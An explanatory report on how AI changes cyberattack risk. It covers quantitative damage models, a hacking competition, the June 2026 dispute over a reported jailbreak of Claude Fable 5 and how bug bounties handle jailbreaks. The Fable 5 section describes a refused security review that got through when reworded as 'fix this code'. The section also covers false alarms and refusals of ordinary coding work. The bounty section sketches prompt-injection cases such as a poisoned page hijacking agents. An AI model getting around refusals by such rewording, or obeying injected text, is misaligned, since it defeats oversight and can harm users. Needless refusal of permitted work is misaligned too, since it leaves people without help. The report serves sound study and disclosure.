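A government may want to know how much damage to expect, which no exercise measures directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the nonprofit SaferAI, estimate it for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each of their models multiplies four numbers:

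Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI can increase any of the four, so the formula covers both capability uplift and throughput uplift.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are skilled criminal groups of about ten people. They get in through a known flaw in an internet-connected system, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes AI gives them no significant help. The model treats finding a target and obtaining tools as certain, because no attempt would happen otherwise. The other nine steps can fail.

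| Step | Best estimate of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding out what is on the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
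| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Each figure is meant to be the chance of success for an attacker who has completed the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent. Multiplying the figures gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues assume 10 such groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8 million in damage per success. The expected damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

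Small changes compound quickly in a calculation like this. If AI made each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to succeed (66% instead of 60% for the first, for example), the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to 15%. Likewise, experts who overestimated every step's probability by a tenth would more than double the estimated damage.

The inputs combine data with guesswork. Murray and colleagues arrive at 10 groups by starting from an assumed 700 criminals and gangs that carry out attacks with other people's ransomware. They assume that about 200 of these are skilled ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, and that 40% of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data. They then keep the roughly 29% that would get in by exploiting a vulnerability. The plausible range for the result is 1 to 40 groups.

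Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200. The two higher figures depend on a guess that about 10% of attempts succeed, which is higher than the model's own figure of 6.4%. The damage figure is firmer. Most of it is the cost of recovery, about $650,000, taken from a survey by the security company Sophos. The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay.

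To account for AI, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, with 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. Experts estimate how the uncertain numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.

For this ransomware model, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. The researchers then used a computer to repeatedly draw random numbers from the estimated ranges and multiply them, which gave a range of possible damage.

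With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, and rose most for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This happened partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes get in attackers' way. The experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, a flaw in the method that removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes that pull up an average.

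The weakest step in the estimate is inferring an attacker's chances of success from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people. They use Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files, but they concede that it is a poor fit. The models also leave out how defenders might respond to AI.

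Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts only on the ransomware model. The two groups' probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts' estimates of annual damage with AI run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most common value in that simulation was $103 million. AI may still have made a difference even though this is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, and the most common value in a lopsided distribution like this one is well below the average.

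Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures so that experts could identify which ones they dispute, which is harder with a threshold such as "significant uplift".

### A competition between teams

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells cybersecurity training, held a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not use them. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

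The best teams gained most from AI in speed but least in the number of challenges solved. Overall, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% it was only 1.69 times as high. AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast among the top 5%. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

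The figure of 3.2 is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. On the "very easy" challenges, the solve rate was 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. The ratio is higher for the "easy" challenges (3.4 against 2.2), although the gap is smaller.

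In the competition covered by Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the organisers controlled only the challenges and the time limit. The article says the competition may have produced the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but teams registered as either AI or human-only, and Hack The Box's description of its method mentions no random assignment. People who had an AI agent ready for a competition may have been more skilled or committed than the average entrant without one. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, which suggests many were not trying very hard.

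Hack The Box also sorted teams by their performance in the competition, whereas RAND distinguished novices from technical participants. A team could therefore reach the top 5% because its members were skilled or because its agent was good. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, its results for elite AI teams come from just six teams.

The company also has a commercial interest in the findings. It concludes that AI makes security teams much more productive, but only if people have the skills to direct it, and it sells training in those skills. The data may still be accurate, but they can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

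### What each design can show

| Study | Whose abilities | How they used AI | Refusals | Date of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people | Chatbots, with their own prompts | Slowed many people down | Up to August 2025 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | The agent's, with little human help | Coding agent, with simple prompts | Did not prevent success | April 2026 |
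| Che and colleagues | Models', then novices' | Requests that researchers had split into steps | Rare | Mid-2025 |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers from amateurs to states | No direct test, only estimates | Assumes attackers avoid them | October 2025 |
| Hack The Box | Competitors at all levels | Agents, with human supervision | Not discussed | November 2025 |

None of these studies tests how much AI helps the most capable attackers. RAND deliberately studied less skilled people, and Murray and colleagues had to rely on model-generated guesses about state espionage. A small uplift for novices therefore gives little reassurance to a developer whose threshold concerns experts.

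The exercises also differ from real attacks in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A capture-the-flag player knows that a solution exists and doesn't have to worry about defenders or the police. But a real attacker may have months instead of hours, and can pay other people for help.

In biology, measured uplift has differed between computer tasks and laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models enabled novices to outperform people with only the internet, and even experts, on tasks done at a computer. A 2025 trial in a physical laboratory did not find a comparable benefit. One explanation was that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations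 and found that the models had also frequently given wrong advice. Models' advice had become more accurate by 2026, so the lack of benefit may have been partly temporary.

Results also depend on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. RAND's participants wrote their own prompts, so the study was a fair test of what ordinary users would have got from a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could get by using an agent or following a good guide. To find an upper limit on uplift, researchers would have to train the participants and give them the best available tools.

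Two sound studies can seem to conflict because they treat refusals differently. RAND measured the help people got from models that sometimes refused, while Murray and colleagues estimated the risk if attackers could avoid refusals. A trial could measure both by adding a third group whose version of the model never refuses. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much help the safeguards withheld.

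Every study in the table is limited by the age of its models, since none covers those of late 2026. The results for people without AI should stay valid longer, because human skill changes more slowly than models do. Researchers who keep their exercises can test new models against old human results, as RAND did, but they lose the benefits of random assignment. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of uplift trials. The emerging solutions they describe include standard task libraries and tracking versions of the testing software.

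Standard tasks make results from different years comparable, but only until models can solve them all. Results on replacement tasks can't be compared with the earlier ones. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams solved every challenge in its 2026 competition, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The challenges also changed, so the increase doesn't measure how much the teams improved.

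## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 about a day after hearing, by most accounts, that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken it. A trial of uplift takes months, far longer than the government took to act. The researchers' report was not public, and most people who argued about it had not read it. They disagreed about facts, such as what officials told Anthropic and when, and about whether "jailbreak" and "uplift" were the right words for what the researchers had found.

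### From release to return

The main dates are not in dispute:

- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.
- June 12: Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. It arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and by about 10 pm Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.
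- June 14: Security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.
- June 26: The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* gives the terms of Lutnick's letter. According to the Miami Herald, the letter relied on a 2018 export-control law. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because US rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

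Most of what is known about the events before the letter comes from anonymous sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government asked.

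After the department lifted the controls, a member of Congress asked Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, about Jassy's role. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Kessler said the decision was based on officials' evaluation of how risky it was to let the model spread. When asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department was responsible for such assessments.

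The two sides also give different accounts of June 12. Officials gave theirs, mostly anonymously, to Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026; *They screwed us*, 2026) and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to the company.

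| Question | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour a new executive order on cybersecurity and AI | The government explicitly approved it |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours trying to persuade it to withdraw the model | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes and no details |
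| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it said the jailbreak was not serious | No, it never refused to fix anything |
| Who had found a bypass? | Amazon and five other companies | Anthropic knew of one potential jailbreak shared with the government |
| What did the bypass open up? | The full hacking abilities of the stronger model | Routine defensive work that other models can also do |

The accounts of the refusal may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that it worked on other models and that it showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Officials who wanted a fix could have taken that as a refusal, even if Anthropic saw it as a reply to a mistaken complaint. It is also unclear how many companies found a jailbreak. Axios reports that at least five others called officials, but a company could have called about the danger without finding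 a jailbreak itself.

The last row is harder to reconcile, and the best evidence on it is Amazon's report.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist to whom Anthropic had shown it. In a post for her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to her, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

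On June 30, Anthropic added that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Moussouris does not mention a demonstration, but she and Anthropic may be describing the same thing, because a script that tests a patch by trying the attack and checking that it fails will also demonstrate the flaw when run on the unpatched code.

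Fixing a newly planted flaw is better evidence that a model can find flaws by itself than fixing a catalogued one, because the model may have been trained on the published patch for a catalogued flaw. A planted flaw may be easy to spot, though. Anthropic's statement of June 12 did not mention the planted flaws. It described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and called them all relatively simple. Outsiders cannot check how difficult either kind was without the report.

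### The government's case

Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos since April because it could break into software. Kahn notes in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards might therefore give the public some of the abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

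The warning also came from a credible source. Amazon had the staff to test the model competently, and its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to keep quiet. The technique also had at least one use for attackers. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's software.

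Officials responded to the complaint that they had singled out one company. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. By that reasoning, a temporary ban could be worthwhile even if rival models caught up soon afterwards.

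Accounts differ on what the government wanted Anthropic to do. Sacks described a request to fix one jailbreak or withdraw the model, but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Developers can often block a particular technique, but none knows how to block all of them. Anthropic replied that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the demand was mistaken because any model can be jailbroken and because this case was "the system working as intended" rather than a jailbreak.

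Officials lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique in most but not all cases, which suggests that they did not require a complete fix.

The jailbreak also does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public. Citing one unnamed source, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan's summary says the White House suspected the group of using the jailbreak Amazon found, which would make the jailbreak far more serious. Albergotti does not report that suspicion and says it is unclear how the group got in. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

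There was also distrust before Fable 5's release. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls. Anthropic had also given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the government had approved. If worries like these drove the order, agreeing on whether "fix this code" was a jailbreak would not have ended the dispute.

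### The security professionals' case

Moussouris argued that the researchers had shown a model doing the most valuable thing it can do for defenders, which is to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. A request to fix one's own code can look the same as a request to fix somebody else's, so any safeguard that judges only the request will block defenders along with attackers. She concluded that developers could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

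Moussouris had seen a similar problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments to control arms and dual-use exports, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered the reports and samples defenders exchange when responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Her argument is strong for a model that anyone can use. It is weaker if the developer can verify who is asking and so treat an auditor and a thief differently even when their requests are identical. Mythos 5 works this way, but she later pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for access.

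Stamos made a different argument, that Fable 5's output was still far from an attack. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos said that Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept had alarmed the White House. A proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for breaking in, but it also helps security teams understand what they have to protect. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. Fable 5 could not take the entire Linux kernel and find all its security bugs, and Amazon had not claimed that it could.

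The open letter, addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, said that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". It said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same kind of code review. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which similarly helps find and patch vulnerabilities. The letter had more than 40 signatures on the evening of June 14, about 100 the next day, and 126 when SC Media counted them that week, including at least 26 from current and former heads of security.

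Those 126 signatures show how widely security professionals depend on such tools, but they don't show that each signatory assessed Amazon's findings. Moussouris said the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report. She had read it because Anthropic asked for her opinion, though she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Some in the profession criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. There is a tension in the letter's complaint that the order took the "best models away from defenders". If other models are just as good, defenders lost little, but if Fable 5 is better, attackers might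 gain from it too.

The signatories could answer that Fable 5 is better overall but no better at the tasks in Amazon's report. That answer is consistent, but it depends on the safeguards holding for the tasks where Fable 5 is better.

The order did hurt defenders, including some inside the government. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts were told they would lose access to Mythos, which officials had been testing as a way to find weaknesses in government systems.

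### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic first responded on the day of the order, saying that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. By June 30 it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it named the models it had tested. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

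If these results are right, the report did not show Fable 5 giving attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself. It gave no success rates, so the results don't show whether the weaker models needed more attempts. They are still fairly convincing, because other companies can run GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on the same code, and Amazon and the government both had the report.

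The comparison is weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. Problems that every model can solve can't be used to tell which model is best, so Amazon's examples may have been too simple to show whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says that the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes a test of the technique on harder flaws.

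The demonstration of an exploit is also hard to classify under Anthropic's own rules. In the categories Anthropic published after the relaunch, finding a flaw is low-risk if other models can find it too, but exploit development is high-risk, with no such exception. Whether the classifiers should have stopped the demonstration therefore depends on whether a proof of concept counts as an exploit, and security professionals disagree about that. Anthropic called the episode a "borderline case".

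### Which definitions make each side right

Under the formal definition of a jailbreak, a judge checks whether the answer fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt, so the result here depends on what one takes that prompt to be:

- If it is the request that Fable 5 refused, to review some code for security issues, there is no jailbreak. Fable 5 did refuse it and did answer the reworded version, but defenders make such requests every day, and nothing in this one is malicious. Moussouris is right on this reading.
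- If it is an unstated request for help in breaking into the software, the judge has to decide whether a patch fulfils it. A patch shows where the flaw is, which is part of what an attacker needs. A strict judge would want a working attack and return false for most of the output. A lenient one would return true, at least for the demonstration, and the government would be right.

NIST's definition is simpler to apply because it depends only on whether the user intended to get around restrictions on the output. The Amazon researchers were jailbreaking Fable 5 because they were testing its safeguards, but a programmer who typed the same three words to repair a website would not be. The definition makes sense as a description of what people do, but a classifier can't apply it because the words are the same in both cases.

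Some security experts also use the broad sense. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), Bruce Schneier wrote that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic also accepts the word "jailbreak", but classes this one as minor because it reached only the safety margin.

Uplift depends on which flaws an attacker wants to find. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the uplift over GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 was about zero in Anthropic's tests, and the open letter is right that Fable 5 gave no unique advantage. But suppose, using invented numbers, that rival models find 10% of harder flaws and Mythos 5 finds 70%. A jailbreak that unlocked all of the underlying model's abilities would then give an attacker 60 percentage points of uplift on those flaws, while one that worked only on simple flaws would give none. Amazon's examples, as Anthropic and Moussouris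 describe them, are consistent with either kind of jailbreak.

A better test would ask Fable 5 to fix code containing recently discovered flaws that rival models miss, and compare its results with Mythos 5's. Until someone had run such a test, officials had some reason to ask for a short pause. The published evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, reported by Fox Business, that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

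### The new classifier and its costs

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not variations on it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect dozens of blocked requests.

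When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The new classifier therefore seems to do little to stop an attacker from finding flaws as simple as those in the report. It helps only if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's wording here. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's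 *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The new guardrails also caused more false alarms on ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In July, Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that she had predicted this, and called the guardrails "friendly fire". She also thought that every US developer was now under pressure to block too much to avoid being the next target of export controls. She wanted to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

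Her June prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, but it did so by making Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming, and the same help was still available from other models.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

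Anthropic has since changed the limit that the Amazon researchers crossed. Anthropic says in its documentation for Fable 5.1, a later and more capable model, that it will allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safety margin is wider than before, but the safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. A user who asks Fable 5.1 to review code for security issues should get an answer without rewording the request.

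## Reporting jailbreaks and rating their severity

After the June dispute, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. The comparison works only if people can report, compare and fix jailbreaks in much the same way as software flaws. Most AI companies' reporting rules do not treat jailbreaks as software flaws.

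### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

A jailbreak seems to fit CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which is a condition that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For example, a developer may have a policy that its model should not help build ransomware, and a jailbreak lets a user violate it. The repair process also looks similar to that for other software vulnerabilities. A researcher writes down the prompts, and the developer repeats them and then trains a classifier to block them, as Anthropic did with the technique from Amazon. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

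Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for treating jailbreaks differently. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say whom it harms. Second, it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a problem. Third, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

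According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find the next jailbreak, or how much harm it would do. Ordinary software also never seems to run out of flaws, and people still report and fix them one by one.

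A software patch usually removes a flaw for good. If a library's website lets members see each other's loans, a programmer can add the missing check, and no rewording of the request will then reveal them. But a classifier trained to block one jailbreak prompt may still miss a paraphrase of it.

Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who repeat a reported prompt and see nothing wrong. The staff cannot tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is false or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred attempts. In that last case, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Small differences between related models, or later changes to the same model, can make the problem disappear and come back.

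The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model says. The same added text might get a model to swear in one conversation and write malware in another. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a feature that Google wants to keep. Google responds to an abuse risk by limiting misuse at scale. Most jailbreaks are closer to abuse risks, since the feature they abuse is the model's ability to answer requests in any wording.

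In another comparison, Resilient Cyber likens a jailbreak to exploiting a vulnerability. The vulnerability would then be an error in where refusal training or a classifier draws the line between allowed and forbidden content. This would explain Google's trouble with duplicates, because two researchers could report very different prompts that exploit the same error, and no engineer could trace both to the same faulty line of code.

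### What the companies accept

Companies that run bug bounties have to decide which flaws to pay for. The criteria that Google (2023) published when it began offering rewards for flaws in generative AI depend mostly on who is harmed. They cover prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or property. They exclude jailbreaks in the user's own session and harm that is "already possible with other tools", such as finding a flaw in open-source software that existing scanners could find. Google thus judged harm against a baseline almost three years before Anthropic's draft scale did.

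In October 2025 Google replaced those rules with a separate AI programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. But heise online's article *Google* lists prompt injections as qualifying if they are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. Both can be right if Google pays for the harm an injection does to a victim and not for proof that the model obeys hidden text. Google would then pay for a report of an email that made an assistant delete its owner's files, but not for one that only changed the assistant's tone.

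Google asks people to report jailbreaks through feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could flag a harmful answer but could not describe the method that produced it, and Google sent no acknowledgement. In 2024, Brown and Jaycox said that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

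OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026 for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm, such as biological content in GPT-5. The public programme accepts prompt injection when a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, provided this happens at least 50% of the time.

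The 50% rule helps OpenAI's staff confirm reports, because five attempts at a 50% success rate give them a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But it is a poor guide to danger. A poisoned web page that hijacks 30% of the agents that read it would fail OpenAI's test, yet it would hijack 3,000 agents if 10,000 read it.

Anthropic's main bug bounty, one of its several reporting channels, covers its infrastructure and code. The bounty's policy, dated May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but invites people to report them by email. It does cover ways around the dialog box in Claude Code that asks for permission before the agent runs a command. That box is also a safeguard, but ordinary software enforces it, so engineers can fix it as they would any other software. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name. An injection that got a command past the dialog box would presumably qualify,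 while one that only changed the wording of an answer would not.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate bounty of up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants must first be accepted, and Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this programme pays nothing but is open to everyone.

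According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes and focus on conventional problems, such as stolen company data or access to other users' accounts. The table's prompt injection entries for these two companies are inferences from that description.

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI rewards | Out of scope, with feedback buttons instead | In scope if it harms a victim, for example by changing an account |
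| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time |
| Anthropic, main bounty | Out of scope, but reports welcome by email | Not mentioned by name |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Up to $35,000 for universal ones | Not covered |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | In scope for Fable 5, without payment | Not stated |
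| Meta | Out of scope | Probably only if it causes a conventional breach |
| SpaceXAI | Out of scope, with an email address instead | Probably only if it causes a conventional breach |

These rules mostly follow the distinction between an attacker who is the user and one who is a third party. Prompt injection against someone else causes that person a loss, and an engineer can often change what allowed it, such as an agent's permission to send email without asking. A jailbreak may produce only a bad answer on the attacker's own screen. If that answer helps someone build a working weapon, the victims are people outside the conversation, and rules based on harm to users' accounts don't cover them. The private campaigns and the biological bounty cover some of these cases.

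### Who may talk about a jailbreak

In ordinary software security, a researcher who reports a flaw typically agrees to keep it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the vendor fixes it. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic also supports researchers in its main bounty program who want to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic encourages people who find a vulnerability in several companies' AI services to report it to each company.

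The terms for the most dangerous jailbreaks are much stricter. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to discuss any jailbreak with anyone outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, under which "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" are confidential.

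Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is necessary while a jailbreak still works, because criminals could use it. They object to secrecy with no end date, which they think protects companies' reputations more than the public. A researcher bound by an open-ended non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may be unable to warn a government, or a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment.

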